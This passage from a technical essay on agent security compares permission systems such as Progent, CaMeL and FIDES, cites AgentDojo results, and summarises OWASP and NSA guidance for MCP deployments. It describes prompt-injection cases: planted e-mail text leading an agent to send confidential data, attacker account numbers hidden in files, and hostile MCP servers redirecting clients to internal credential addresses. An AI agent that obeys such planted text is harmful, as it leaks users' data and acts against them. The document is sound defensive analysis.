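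The work of defining narrow permissions also doesn't carry over well from one application to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its permission system on AgentDojo's four applications, and each needed its own way of classifying actions, restrictions and keywords. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, which people find hard to write.

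Simple policies are easier to get right but can make an agent much less useful. Before the agent starts, one of AgentDojo's defences removes every tool that seems unnecessary. In the banking tests in *The Same Zero*, this defence stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without protection.

Progent has a model write the rules, and its results suggest that this works for most everyday requests. But the user's request has to be clear. If someone asks the agent to "sort out the billing repository", even a careful policy writer would have to grant broad permissions.

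### Approval by habit

All three systems leave some decisions to the user, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers on the danger of this "user fatigue" and adds that even experts make mistakes. For example, the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

The NSA warns that a server can also change after the user has approved it, as in the WhatsApp rug pull.

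Asking the user less often should help. Suppose a colleague sends a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. Once the planning model had read the list, FIDES would ask the user about every call. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to vouch for the list, then carry out all ten items. The user may take a single question more seriously, but a careless yes now authorises ten actions.

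Kolluri and colleagues count how many approvals a task needs and assume that the user would grant them, so their figures show that users have less to do but don't show whether they make better decisions. Progent's perfect score with manual review has a related weakness, since people who know they are in a security test probably read prompts more carefully than people who answer dozens a day.

### Approved destinations

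A limit on outgoing connections works even if the model, the policy and the user all miss an attack. The NSA recommends sending all outside traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods of access. Such a proxy could let an agent read a public website but not submit anything to it.

The Model Context Protocol recommends a similar proxy for hosts that run on a company's servers. During login, a hostile MCP server can send the client to an internal address, such as the one where cloud machines get their credentials. Error messages may then leak what the client finds to the attacker. A proxy that blocks internal addresses prevents this even if nobody spots the hostile server.

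Data can still leave through an approved address, as it can with a credential broker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits e-mail, planted text can get the agent to send confidential data in a plausible message.

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES work better because they record who may read the data as well as where it is going. But they can also let unnecessary data through. If an auditor may read the whole transaction record, the permitted-flow rule lets the agent send the card number along with the payment date. Preventing this requires checking what the task needs, for example with software that rewrites the tool call's arguments.

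### Work that needs broad access

An assistant that can only open issues in one repository has limited use. Much of an agent's value comes from reading something and deciding what to do next, which strict policies restrict. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as tasks where the right actions depend on data the agent has not yet read. For office work, the figure was only 5%.

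Tracking where data comes from cannot fully protect some of these tasks. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to use an account number from an untrusted source. An attacker's account number in the same file would have the same label, so the user has to check the payee. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently developed systems have trouble with the same few cases, and suggests that these cases mark a general limit of data tracking.

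For most other work, an agent that needs broad access over a month doesn't need all of it for each request. Progent added only modest overhead in the *Kairos* tests, which supports granting access separately for each task. An agent that fixes a bug in the morning and answers e-mail in the afternoon can use a narrow policy for each task, so that text planted in an e-mail can't get it to access the code.

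### Guidance from OWASP and the NSA

OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, lists the main security risks of systems that use the protocol. Exposed secrets and poor token management rank first, followed by permissions that grow over time. Weak authentication is seventh, and over-sharing of context is tenth.

Here are the main recommendations from OWASP's page on growing permissions and from the NSA's guidance:

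| Subject | OWASP | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Write down what each agent should do and grant only the matching scopes | Deny each server the files and networks it doesn't need |
| Credentials | Use tokens that expire and belong to one agent | Add expiry times and protection against reuse to messages |
| Tool calls | Allow only listed actions, with several confirmations for high-impact ones | Check arguments against the schema, the expected range and the purpose of the call |
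| Isolation | Run actions in a sandbox | Sandbox each tool, and keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data |
| Oversight | Review permissions regularly and whenever they change | Log every call with its exact parameters, and scan the network for unprotected servers |

Most of this is ordinary security practice and is consistent with the test results above. The NSA recommends logging exact parameters, but these logs need redaction because they can contain secrets. It also advises companies to process private data with local MCP servers, which keeps the data away from outside operators but is safe only if the servers run in a sandbox.

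There appears to be no survey of how many deployed MCP servers use scoped authorisation. The NSA writes that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish, for example, permission to read from permission to delete. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that the most common ways of giving agents access to business software, code and databases expose highly privileged secrets. Okta sells software for managing such access. Neither organisation gives a percentage.
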